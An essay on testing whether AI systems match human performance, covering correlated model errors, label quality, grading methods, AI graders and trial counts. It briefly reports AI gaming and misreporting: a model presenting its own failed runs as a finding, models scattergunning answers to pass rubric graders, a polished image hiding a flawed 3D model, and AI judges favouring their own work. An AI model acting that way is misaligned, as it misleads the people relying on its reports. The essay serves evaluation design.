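*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, Institute for Defense Analyses, 2018) describes a radar that detects targets by their movement. Fast vehicles stand out clearly, so if the radar misses them, it has a fault that engineers should be able to fix. With slow vehicles, wind can cause false alarms even when the radar works correctly, and raising the detection threshold to reduce them also removes some real detections. A stationary vehicle may look just like its surroundings to the radar, in which case perhaps no design will find it. If people with binoculars can see that vehicle, a requirement to match them may be impossible to meet with that sensor.

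The same trade-off may lie behind some car accidents. According to Sparrow and colleagues, Tesla's radar produced so many false alarms for stationary objects that the company designed Autopilot to ignore them, leaving the driver to avoid obstacles such as a parked fire engine. Press reports suggested that Uber had put a comfortable ride ahead of caution in a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian. The investigations were unfinished when the paper came out, but Sparrow and colleagues thought both systems had probably behaved as their designers intended. A requirement that limits only false alarms encourages this kind of design.

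Developers may set the balance between misses and false alarms long before the acceptance test. When targets are rare, they often train a model on roughly equal numbers of scenes with and without a target, and penalise false alarms more heavily than misses. The buyer should therefore tell the supplier before training begins how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

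A score for one machine doesn't show how a force of them will perform. If three human lookouts each miss 10 per cent of vehicles and their misses are independent, all three will miss a given vehicle only 0.1 per cent of the time. Three copies of one model with the same view may all miss the same 10 per cent. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same moment across an operating force.

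The average doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose 100 posts each miss an intruder one night in ten. If the lookouts are humans who fail independently, about ten posts fail on a typical night, and very rarely more than 20. If they are identical machines in identical conditions, all 100 fail together one night in ten and none fail on the other nights. The average is ten failures a night in both cases, but an enemy who learns what the machines miss can get past every post at once.

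Real copies don't always agree, because their cameras have different views and some models include an element of chance. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between language models' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. The correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. If two lookouts each miss 10 per cent and their errors have a correlation of *r*, both miss 1 + 9*r* per cent of the time. That is 1 per cent if they are independent, 4.8 per cent at 0.42 and 8.2 per cent at 0.80. A second supplier would therefore help, but much less than if the two lookouts' errors were independent.

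Other studies have also found that models share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used estimation questions and found, on one data set, a correlation of about 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers.

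A buyer who wants a second model to check the first may have to trade accuracy for independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers and found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and one with openly available weights. The open-weight model may be the more independent check, but it is less capable and makes more mistakes. Taking a majority vote doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

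With three or more machines, the correlation between pairs no longer determines how often they all fail. If three lookouts each miss 10 per cent and every pair has a correlation of 0.42, all three could miss together between 0 and 4.8 per cent of the time. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2 per cent, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. But 17 problems is a small sample, and errors in the answer key could also make all the models appear to fail.

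Joint failure also depended on the form of the question. On 10 of 79 science questions, every model was wrong when it had to write its own answer. When the models could choose from a list, at least one model answered each question correctly. With so many models, one will often pick the right option by luck. A test of joint failure should therefore use the form of answer that the job requires.

Human errors aren't fully independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from three companies, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier work, so the comparison is rough. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images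 of skin lesions. Both pairs failed together more often than chance would predict, and the dermatologists' results overlapped more than the models' did.

Toups and colleagues also examined commercial speech recognition from 2020 to 2022. Three companies' systems misidentified 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent of spoken digits. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 per cent of the digits, but they all failed on 12.9 per cent. Across several tasks, when one company's system improved, only about 10 per cent of the gains came on cases that the other two had got wrong, although these cases made up 27 per cent of the errors it could have corrected. A new version can therefore raise average performance while barely reducing the failures that all the systems share.

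None of these experiments involved lookouts at separate posts, so a buyer can't copy their correlations into a contract. The test team has to run several machines and several people through the same events, and count how often all the machines miss an event and how often all the people do. The requirement can then limit joint misses directly, for example by allowing no more than 1 per cent of vehicles to pass all three posts unseen.

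### Stricter readings and what they cost

A buyer who doesn't trust averages can require the machine to be no worse than people in *every* condition. With a 5-point margin, the machine in the example would have to raise its score in fog from 44 per cent to at least 75. The supplier may have to devote most of its effort to weather that seldom occurs, and the test team needs enough people and enough trials in each condition. The risk of rejecting a good machine also grows. If a machine has a 95 per cent chance of passing in each of ten conditions, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about 60 per cent. The parties have to agree on a short list of conditions beforehand, because almost any machine will look worse than people in some condition if someone divides the results finely enough.

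Another option is to compare the worst tenth of cases. This doesn't work for single hits and misses, because if the machine and people both miss 12 per cent, the worst tenth consists entirely of misses for each. Testers have to score larger units, such as one-hour watches, and compare the machine's average over its worst tenth with people's average over theirs. This can expose a weakness that nobody thought to list, such as poor performance in low sun on wet roads. But the result depends directly on only a tenth of the data, which is 20 watches out of 200. The machine could also pass despite being much worse than people in fog, if people do equally badly at the end of a night shift.

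The strictest requirement is that the machine make no new kinds of serious error. One argument for it is that organisations have had years to prepare for human mistakes. A second lookout knows that the first may doze off, but does not know that a machine may mistake a striped vehicle for a fence. A machine can match human accuracy and still make such errors. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) tested whether people and image-recognition networks failed on the same altered pictures. It used Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. People's errors overlapped with one another's well beyond chance, and the networks' errors overlapped even more. Between people and networks, kappa was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

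If a person and a machine are each right 88 per cent of the time and kappa is zero, then about 106 of the machine's 120 errors in 1,000 pictures are on pictures the person gets right. These networks are old, and an error on a different picture isn't necessarily a different kind of error or a serious one. Even so, a buyer shouldn't assume that a machine with a human-level score will fail where people fail.

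Testing alone can't show that new serious errors never happen. Sparrow and colleagues observe that developers who want a system accepted generally have to argue that worse outcomes are also rarer, and that the bad ones are rare enough to justify the risk. For systems that contain explosives or propellants, the limit on the chance of a catastrophe is typically one in a million or one in ten million. No test programme can run enough trials to confirm such a figure, so engineers rely on analysis as well. A ban on new errors can also do harm, because it would reject a machine that removed ten familiar fatal errors and introduced one unfamiliar one. A limit on the total harm from serious errors would accept that machine, though the buyer would still need to prepare people for the unfamiliar error.

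### Should a buyer accept a machine that is worse in fog?

If fog makes up only 10 per cent of cases, the machine finds 935 out of 1,000 vehicles and people find 890. A buyer who rejects the machine because of its score in fog would miss 45 more vehicles. People's performance also varies with conditions, and armies post human lookouts at night even though they see better by day. The buyer could also use the machine in clear weather and people in fog, which would find 971 vehicles, more than either would find alone.

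However, the share of fog may not stay at 10 per cent. An opponent who learns that the machine does worse in fog will wait for it, and once more than a fifth of vehicles arrive in fog, human lookouts perform better overall. The people harmed may also be different from those who benefit, for example if one valley has most of the fog. Dividing the work by weather helps only if someone notices the fog in time and trained lookouts are available. Sparrow and colleagues note that people are bad at staying alert for long periods with nothing to do, and that their skills fade when a machine does the work. The lookouts should therefore take over the watch completely when fog comes in and practise between fogs, which reduces the savings from buying the machine.

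For work without an opponent, such as counting vehicles in archive photographs, the average over the expected conditions seems the better standard, provided that no single error has very serious consequences. A guard post also needs a minimum for each condition an opponent could exploit. In the example, that could mean requiring an average no more than 5 points below people's and at least 75 per cent in fog. The machine would fail because it now scores 44 per cent in fog, but the buyer could still accept it for clear weather only.

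## Who decides what a good result is when a task has no single right answer?

The guard-post examples assumed that the test team knew how many vehicles had passed. On a test range the team does know, so it can score any observer, human or machine, against the true count.

Much of the work that buyers want AI to do can't be checked against a known fact. An analyst who counts vehicles in ten-year-old aerial photographs can't go back and look, so the count can only be compared with what other people saw in the same photographs. If the job is to decide what to do about the vehicles, there may be no single right answer, because two competent officers can write different plans that are both good. Somebody then has to judge the plans.

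A single task often mixes facts with judgement. Choosing the route in an evacuation plan takes judgement, but testers can calculate whether the lorries carry enough fuel for it. They should score the checkable parts separately, because a panel that likes the plan may not check the fuel.

### When the answer key is only what people saw

Suppose a photograph shows a lorry under a camouflage net. Three labellers see an empty field, so the answer key reads "no vehicle". If a machine then correctly reports a vehicle, the test team counts it as a false alarm.

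Enough mislabelled photographs can reverse a comparison between a machine and a human. Suppose the labellers' answer key is wrong for 50 photographs out of 1,000. On the other 950, the machine and a newly recruited human observer each give 930 right answers. On the 50 mislabelled photographs, the machine is right 40 times. The observer, who had the same training as the labellers, makes most of the same mistakes and is right only 10 times.

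| | Score against the labels | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 94% | 97% |
| New human observer | 97% | 94% |

The observer scores 3 points higher than the machine against these labels but is actually 3 points less accurate. Even a perfect machine would score only 95 per cent, so a machine can beat the observer only by copying some of the labellers' mistakes. The problem is worse if the labellers' own answers serve as the human baseline, because those answers match the labels 100 per cent of the time.

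The remedy is better evidence than the labellers had, such as a second sensor or the records of the unit that owned the vehicles. The team should use it to recheck the 60 photographs on which the machine's answer differs from the key, and also a random sample of those on which the two match. Rechecking only the 60 would put the machine's score at 98 per cent instead of 97, because it would miss the 10 photographs that the machine and the labellers got wrong in the same way. The team should also keep each labeller's answer, because a key that rests on a two-to-one vote is weak evidence that the machine made a mistake.

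Where the labellers' judgments are the best evidence available, nobody can show that the machine is better than people. A test can still show that the machine agrees with the labellers about as often as another qualified person does, and a buyer can make that a requirement in a contract.

### Four ways to judge open-ended work

Evaluators of plans, reports and designs mostly use one of four methods. Bad work can pass under any of them, as the table shows for an evacuation plan.

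| Method | Question for the judge | How a bad plan could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Blind choice between two plans | Which is better? | The other plan was worse |
| Rubric (a list of criteria) | Does the plan meet each criterion? | It depends on a weak bridge, and no criterion mentions bridges |
| Acceptance by a client | Would you use it? | It looks convincing, and the client misses the error |
| Agreement with trusted decision-makers | Is this what they would have chosen? | They would have made the same mistake |

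### Blind choice by experts: GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a large OpenAI test based on blind comparisons. Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, turned examples of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the finished product. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Each model attempted each of these 220 tasks three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

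The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of the time. This is further from parity than it looks, because ties count as successes. If one comparison in ten is a tie, a model that wins or ties half the time has won 40 per cent and lost 50 per cent. A contract that uses this measure has to specify how ties count.

Models have improved a good deal since then. OpenAI has an internal successor to GDPval, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Without the scores themselves, a buyer can't tell from this gain whether experts now prefer the model's work to a professional's.

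A blind comparison shows which piece of work experts prefer, but a buyer may need to know whether the losing piece is usable or harmful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to look again at work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. In about 29 per cent of the new ratings, the experts judged the work bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3 per cent of ratings were catastrophic, a category for harmful errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23 per cent, the experts judged the model's work better than the human's. In the remaining ratings, nearly half of the total, they found it acceptable but weaker. A buyer who only needs usable work would be wrong to count those as failures. A buyer worried about harmful errors learns little from a win rate, because a loss caused by a wrong diagnosis counts the same as one caused by dull writing.

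Appearance also affects the choice. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, mainly for formatting faults, its win rate rose by 5 points. Letting appearance count is reasonable for a sales presentation, but for a bridge-loading calculation the buyer should have someone score accuracy separately. The choice also wasn't perfectly blind, since the models' writing styles differed and Grok's output occasionally identified it as Grok.

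### When the graders disagree

The GDPval experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. If every comparison had a right answer, there were no ties and graders made independent mistakes, each grader would be right about 82 per cent of the time (0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71).

Mistakes of this kind pull every result towards 50 per cent. A machine whose work is really better in 30 per cent of cases would win about 37 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.824 + 0.7 × 0.176). Careless grading therefore helps the weaker side, and may help a weaker machine pass when the requirement is only to be "as good as" a person. Taking the majority verdict of three such graders would raise accuracy to about 92 per cent and lower the machine's win rate to about 33 per cent.

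Adding graders helps only if their disagreement comes from mistakes. Suppose half the officers on a panel want a short report with a recommendation and the other half want all the evidence laid out. A hundred more officers would split the same way, and the average would describe a report that neither half wants. The buyer can discover this kind of disagreement by asking graders for their reasons, as OpenAI did, and then has to decide which kind of report the job needs.

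### Rubrics and Epoch AI's standard for its own staff

A rubric makes graders state what they are looking for. The freelance marketplace Upwork used rubrics in a study of 322 real jobs that human freelancers had already completed to their clients' satisfaction. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, experts wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job and labeled each criterion as critical, important, optional or a pitfall. A job counted as complete only if the work met every critical and important criterion.

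Requiring a machine to meet every criterion is much stricter than requiring a high average, just as requiring it to pass in every condition is. If there are ten independent criteria and a machine meets each one on 90 per cent of jobs, it will meet all ten on only 35 per cent. A supplier will naturally quote the 90 per cent average rather than the 35 per cent completion rate.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has used rubrics to test whether models can do its employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. It had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

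The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the rubric items on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) treats this as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. Epoch could hand the task over only if a model met 100 per cent of the items, and the unmet 35 per cent may also be the hardest part.

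Epoch tested six newer models in November, and none met the standard for employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent. But two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre, so the result again depended on whether the models were compared with employees or contractors.

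The two models are 17 points apart even though they have about the same score on Epoch's index of benchmark results. What benchmarks leave out explains part of the gap. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar tests and found the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole job. OpenAI's own results support this. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval requests to 42 per cent of their length by leaving out such things as where to find the data. Employees often get requests like these shortened ones and are expected to ask colleagues for the missing details.

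Some mistakes also pass automatic tests. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A research manager would have sent this work back, even though it would have passed a test that checked only whether the code ran.

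Epoch's results are good evidence about Epoch's own work, but they cover only a handful of tasks at one research organisation, and the selection leans towards tasks AI cannot yet do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove each task once models can do it, the average score may stay low even as AI takes over more of the job. A buyer who wants to know how much of a job AI can do should keep those tasks in and report them separately.

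A model can also exploit a rubric by listing every plausible answer so that one of them might match the criterion, a trick known as scattergunning. A human client would probably notice a report with six different totals, but a grader with a checklist may mark it correct if one total matches. The AI company Mercor (2026) had to change the automatic grader for its APEX-Agents benchmark to give such answers zero, and tuned the new grader using 1,407 rubric items that its staff had labelled by hand.

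### Acceptance by a maintainer or a client

In software projects, a maintainer decides whether work is good enough by reading each proposed change to the program and either merging or rejecting it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that models have shown they can write correct code, and that the test should now be whether the maintainer would merge it. Their company, Cognition, sells an AI coding agent.

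Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes version 1.1 of the benchmark, in which an AI agent works alone to fix one problem in a real open-source project. Graders then apply tests the agent has not seen and a rubric written by the project's maintainers, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, tidiness and the project's conventions. The score therefore predicts whether the maintainers would accept the change, based on criteria they wrote in the rubric. A maintainer who read the finished change might still object to something the rubric left out. Epoch AI, which reviews the quality of benchmarks, rated this one "Not enough info".

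On 27 October 2026, Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which centres on the same question. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1 per cent, in a comparison that Anthropic published in November. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task.

A score of 49.1 per cent is hard to compare with human performance, because maintainers also reject changes that people write. The model is close to human level if they would merge 55 per cent of the changes skilled programmers submit for the same problems, but far below it if they would merge 90 per cent. The buyer needs the human acceptance rate on the same problems, from reviewers who don't know which changes came from a machine.

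The Remote Labor Index applies a client's standard to freelance work such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Scale AI, which helped develop the index, graders judge whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the human's, "such that it would be accepted by a reasonable client". The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index has 240 projects worth a combined $144,000. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of them at launch, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent about eight months later.

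Scale AI reports that graders agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. If two graders each rejected 97.5 per cent of projects at random, they would still agree 95 per cent of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The figure is therefore weak evidence of agreement on borderline projects, which decide whether a machine passes once it nears human level. Test teams should report agreement separately for work that at least one grader accepted.

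A client can also accept work that is wrong. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the building while its 3D model remained flawed. A client who looked only at the picture would have been satisfied until the builder opened the model and found the flaws. Acceptance works best as a test when the person who accepts the work also has to use it. In an earlier trial, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI staff applied roughly that rule, counting a task as complete only if the employee would want to use the result.

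### Triage without an agreed answer: In the Moment

A medic with several casualties must quickly decide whom to treat first, and nobody can find out afterwards what would have happened if the medic had treated them in a different order. Experienced medics disagree about such cases. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, chose battlefield triage for its In the Moment programme for this reason. DARPA planned to give people and algorithms the same scenarios, show their decisions to triage professionals without saying who had made them, and ask which decision-maker the professionals would be willing to delegate to.

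When a task has no single right answer, research in this area defines one for a particular kind of decision-maker. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu et al., 2024) describes a set of triage scenarios based on interviews with triage experts and earlier studies. Each scenario offers several decisions, each labeled as high or low in some attribute. The attributes are risk aversion, protocol focus, fairness, continuing care, utilitarianism and moral desert (the idea that some people deserve treatment more than others). Testers give the model a target, such as high risk aversion, and the model scores a point if it picks the decision with that label.

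Instructions can change whom a model would treat first. *ALIGN* (2025), which describes software for steering language models in this way, gives the example of a thief and a person who tried to stop him. With the target set to high moral desert, the model treated that person before the thief and gave their greater "moral merit" as the reason. Researchers in the DARPA programme have since extended the approach from triage to choosing health insurance, in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025).

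In the thief example, the model does what the testers asked, but treating wounded soldiers that way would break the rules of war, because the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment. A high score therefore shows only that the model follows its target. Commanders, doctors and lawyers have to decide whether that target is acceptable. The results also don't answer DARPA's original question, because medics may be unwilling to leave casualties to a model even if it matches a medic's priorities on paper.

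Another weakness of simple agreement with experts is that it rewards a machine for always siding with the majority. Suppose six out of ten medics would treat casualty A first and four would treat B first. Two of these medics picked at random would agree only 47 per cent of the time, but a machine that chooses A agrees with 60 per cent of them. The machine can thus "agree with medics more than they agree with each other" without being any better at triage than the six. A machine that always follows the majority would also never make the unusual choice that turns out to be right. For triage cases that split the experts, a buyer could require only that a reasonable share of them would defend the machine's choice. Where nearly all the experts agree, the machine should have to match them.

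### AI models as graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use AI models instead. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, only 5 points less than the experts agreed with one another. But an agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader's errors favour the machine or the human. Suppose a grader differs from the experts on 30 comparisons out of 100. If 15 of those errors favour the machine and 15 favour the human, the machine's win rate stays the same. If all 30 favour the machine, its win rate rises by 30 points.

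On the Remote Labor Index, AI judges did err in the models' favour. According to The Decoder, they gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human evaluators did, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. The human scores were 6.3 and 8.3 per cent, so the AI judges' scores must have been around 19 and 21 per cent. If the pass mark were 15 per cent, both models would have passed with an AI judge and failed with a human one. The AI judges did rank the models in the right order, so they may be good enough for a developer checking whether this week's version is better than last week's, though not for a buyer with a fixed pass mark.

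The Center for AI Safety, whose evaluators grade the index, attributes the leniency to AI agents still being poor at operating the software that grading requires. To judge a 3D model, for example, the grader has to open it in the right program and inspect it. A judge that can't do the work properly will often be unable to check it. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports a similar problem with research papers that 936 AI agents wrote over 12 weeks. Running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text.

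Models may also favor their own work. In Epoch's November test, Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Using another company's model as the judge helps less than one might hope, because leading models from different companies tend to make the same grading mistakes.

A buyer can still save money with an AI grader by having people check part of its work. Suppose the grader passes 40 reports out of 200. Experts read all 40 and accept 15. They also read a random 40 of the 160 it failed and accept one, which suggests that about four of the 160 are acceptable. The estimate is then 19 acceptable reports out of 200, or 9.5 per cent, compared with the AI grader's 20 per cent, and the experts have read 80 reports instead of 200. Four of those 19 are estimated from a single report, so if the required share is near 10 per cent, the experts will have to read more of the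 failed reports.

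## How many trials does it take to show that a machine matches people?

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer, a short test can make a poor machine look as good as people. Suppose people and a machine each search 50 scenes, and people get 45 right (90 per cent) and the machine 40 (80 per cent). A standard statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.16: if the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 16 per cent of such trials. Researchers usually call a difference significant only when the p-value is below 0.05, so the machine's supplier can truthfully report "no significant difference from human performance".

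This doesn't show that the machine matches people. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the results reasonably well, runs from 24 points worse than people to 4 points better. If each side had searched 500 scenes and scored the same percentages, the interval would run from about 6 to 14 points worse, and nobody could claim a match. A supplier who only has to avoid a significant difference therefore has the best chance of passing with the smallest test the buyer will accept.

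### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

A buyer who wants evidence that a machine matches people has to say which of three claims the test should support. Superiority means the machine is better than people. Equivalence means the gap is smaller than a stated margin in either direction. Non-inferiority means the machine is not worse by more than the margin, though it may be better by any amount. The table applies a 5-point margin to five invented results.

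| Confidence interval, machine minus people | Superior? | Equivalent? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 to +12 points | Yes | No | Yes |
| +1 to +4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −3 to +9 | No | No | Yes |
| −4 to −1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −12 to +6 | No | No | No |

"As good as a human" usually means non-inferiority. The machine that beats people by 6 to 12 points would fail an equivalence test, which makes sense only if being too good is also a fault. For example, a simulated enemy pilot would be poor training if it flew much better than real enemy pilots.

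With the result of −4 to −1, the machine is almost certainly worse than people but still passes, because the buyer accepted a 5-point margin. The result of −12 to +6 shows no significant difference and supports none of the three claims.

Non-inferiority also gives the supplier a reason to run more trials rather than fewer, because a small test will often fail a machine that matches people. If people and the machine both have a true accuracy of 90 per cent, a test with 50 scenes each and a 5-point margin will pass the machine only about one time in five.

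### Who should set the margin?

The buyer should set the margin before the test, together with the people affected by the result. At a post that 1,000 vehicles pass in a year, a 5-point margin allows the machine to miss up to 50 more vehicles than the lookouts would. The buyer and those affected have to judge whether freeing the lookouts for other work justifies the extra misses, because a statistician can't decide that for them.

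The supplier prefers a wide margin, and a test team that is short of range time may too. A team that can run only 100 trials per side could work backwards from that number and choose a margin of about 10.5 points, which is what such a test suits at 90 per cent success. A machine that was right 80 per cent of the time would then count as matching people who were right 90 per cent of the time. If the budget can't pay for enough trials to test the margin the mission needs, the buyer should say that the test can't settle the question.

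A margin can also look smaller than it is. When the detection rate falls 5 points, from 90 to 85 per cent, misses rise by half, from 10 to 15 per cent. If the old motion sensor already finds 86 per cent, the same margin could also allow a machine worse than the sensor.

Margins also add up over successive purchases. If the buyer compares each new machine with the one it replaces, a 5-point margin allows 85 per cent, then 80, then 75. Comparing every machine with the original human baseline prevents this.

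### How to calculate the number of trials

For trials scored simply as right or wrong, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n per group = (zα + zβ)² [pH(1 − pH) + pM(1 − pM)] / δ²

- pH and pM are the true success rates that the buyer expects of people and of the machine.
- δ is the margin, if the two rates are equal. If the buyer expects the machine to be worse, the expected shortfall comes off the margin, and if better, the expected lead adds to it.
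- zα sets the risk of passing a machine whose shortfall is as large as the margin. It is 1.645 for a one-sided risk of 5 per cent.
- zβ sets the risk of failing a machine that performs as expected. It is 0.842 for 80 per cent power, which means that such a machine passes four times out of five.

A single trial with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the variance of the gap between the success rates of two groups of n trials is the sum in the formula's square brackets divided by n. The standard error is the square root of that variance. For the test to have the chosen risks, δ must equal (zα + zβ) standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula.

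With both rates at 90 per cent, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and (1.645 + 0.842)² is about 6.18. A 5-point margin needs 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.05², or about 445 trials per group. A 2-point margin needs about 2,780. In the next table, the human rate stays at 90 per cent and the other inputs vary.

| Machine's true success rate | Margin | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 points | 445 |
| 90% | 2 points | 2,780 |
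| 90% | 1 point | 11,130 |
| 92% | 5 points | 206 |
| 88% | 5 points | 1,340 |
| 85% | 5 points | No number is enough |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials needed. A machine whose true performance is 2 points worse than people's needs more than six times as many trials as one that is 2 points better. With 80 per cent power, a machine that exactly matches people still has a one in five chance of failing the test. Raising the power to 90 per cent takes about 617 trials per group.

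These figures are for one set of conditions. If the requirement has a separate minimum for fog, where people find 80 per cent of vehicles, testing it with a 5-point margin takes about 790 more trials per group, all in fog.

Showing people and the machine the same scenes can reduce the total number of trials, because only scenes that exactly one of them gets right provide evidence of a difference in accuracy. If both are right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, this happens on 18 per cent of scenes, and the test still needs 445 scenes. If they tend to fail on the same scenes, so that it happens on only 10 per cent, about 250 shared scenes are enough. The reduction may be small in practice, since people and machines often fail on different scenes.

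### Why 450 trials by ten operators count for less

The formula also treats every trial as independent. Few test teams can find 445 operators, so a team might ask ten operators to do 45 trials each. If one of the ten has poor eyesight, all 45 of that operator's results will be low, and the team will have learned more about that person than about operators in general.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per operator and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between operators. For the ten surveillance operators who found between 62 and 94 per cent of targets, ρ would be a little under 0.06 if lasting differences explained all of that spread. Some of it is probably luck, so 0.05 is a reasonable figure to plan with. The design effect is then 1 + 44 × 0.05 = 3.2, so the 450 trials give as much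 information as about 141 independent ones.

If the team ignores this and analyses the results as 450 independent trials, a machine that is 5 points worse than operators in general will pass about 12 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

More trials by the same ten operators won't solve the problem, because their trials can never be worth more than 10/0.05 = 200 independent ones. To reach 445, the team needs about 32 operators doing 45 trials each, or 65 operators doing 10 each. The second plan takes fewer than half as many trials, but the team has to brief and train twice as many people.

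The same correction applies to the machine. If it always gives the same answer to the same picture, ρ is 1, and showing it the picture 45 times counts as one trial. Frames from one short video are nearly as repetitive. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model covered only 220 tasks, so if ρ were 0.3, they would count as about 580 independent comparisons.

### When serious failures are rare

Serious errors are usually too rare for a comparison of percentages. Suppose people make one serious error in every 10,000 trials. If the machine had the same error rate, its chance of completing n trials without one would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at about 30,000 trials. A buyer who sees 30,000 trials without a serious error can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the machine is no worse than people. At one trial every five minutes, day and night, the test would take 104 days. The number of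 trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, so the one-in-a-million limit typical of systems that contain explosives would require 3 million.

A machine that matches people exactly has only a 5 per cent chance of passing such a test. To have an 80 per cent chance, it has to be about 13 times safer than people. The buyer can make the test fairer to good machines by running more trials and allowing one or two failures.

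| Serious failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing for a machine ten times safer than people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

The parties have to choose the row of the table before they start testing, because a supplier who can extend the test after each failure will have more than a 5 per cent chance of getting a bad machine through.

The human rate is also uncertain. If an armed force has recorded 10 serious errors in 100,000 human trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 5,400 to one in 20,900. If it is one in 20,900, the machine would need about 62,000 failure-free trials instead of 30,000. Few organisations have counted their own serious errors over 100,000 trials, so the human rate will often be less certain than the machine's.

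### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

Road deaths are rarer still. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

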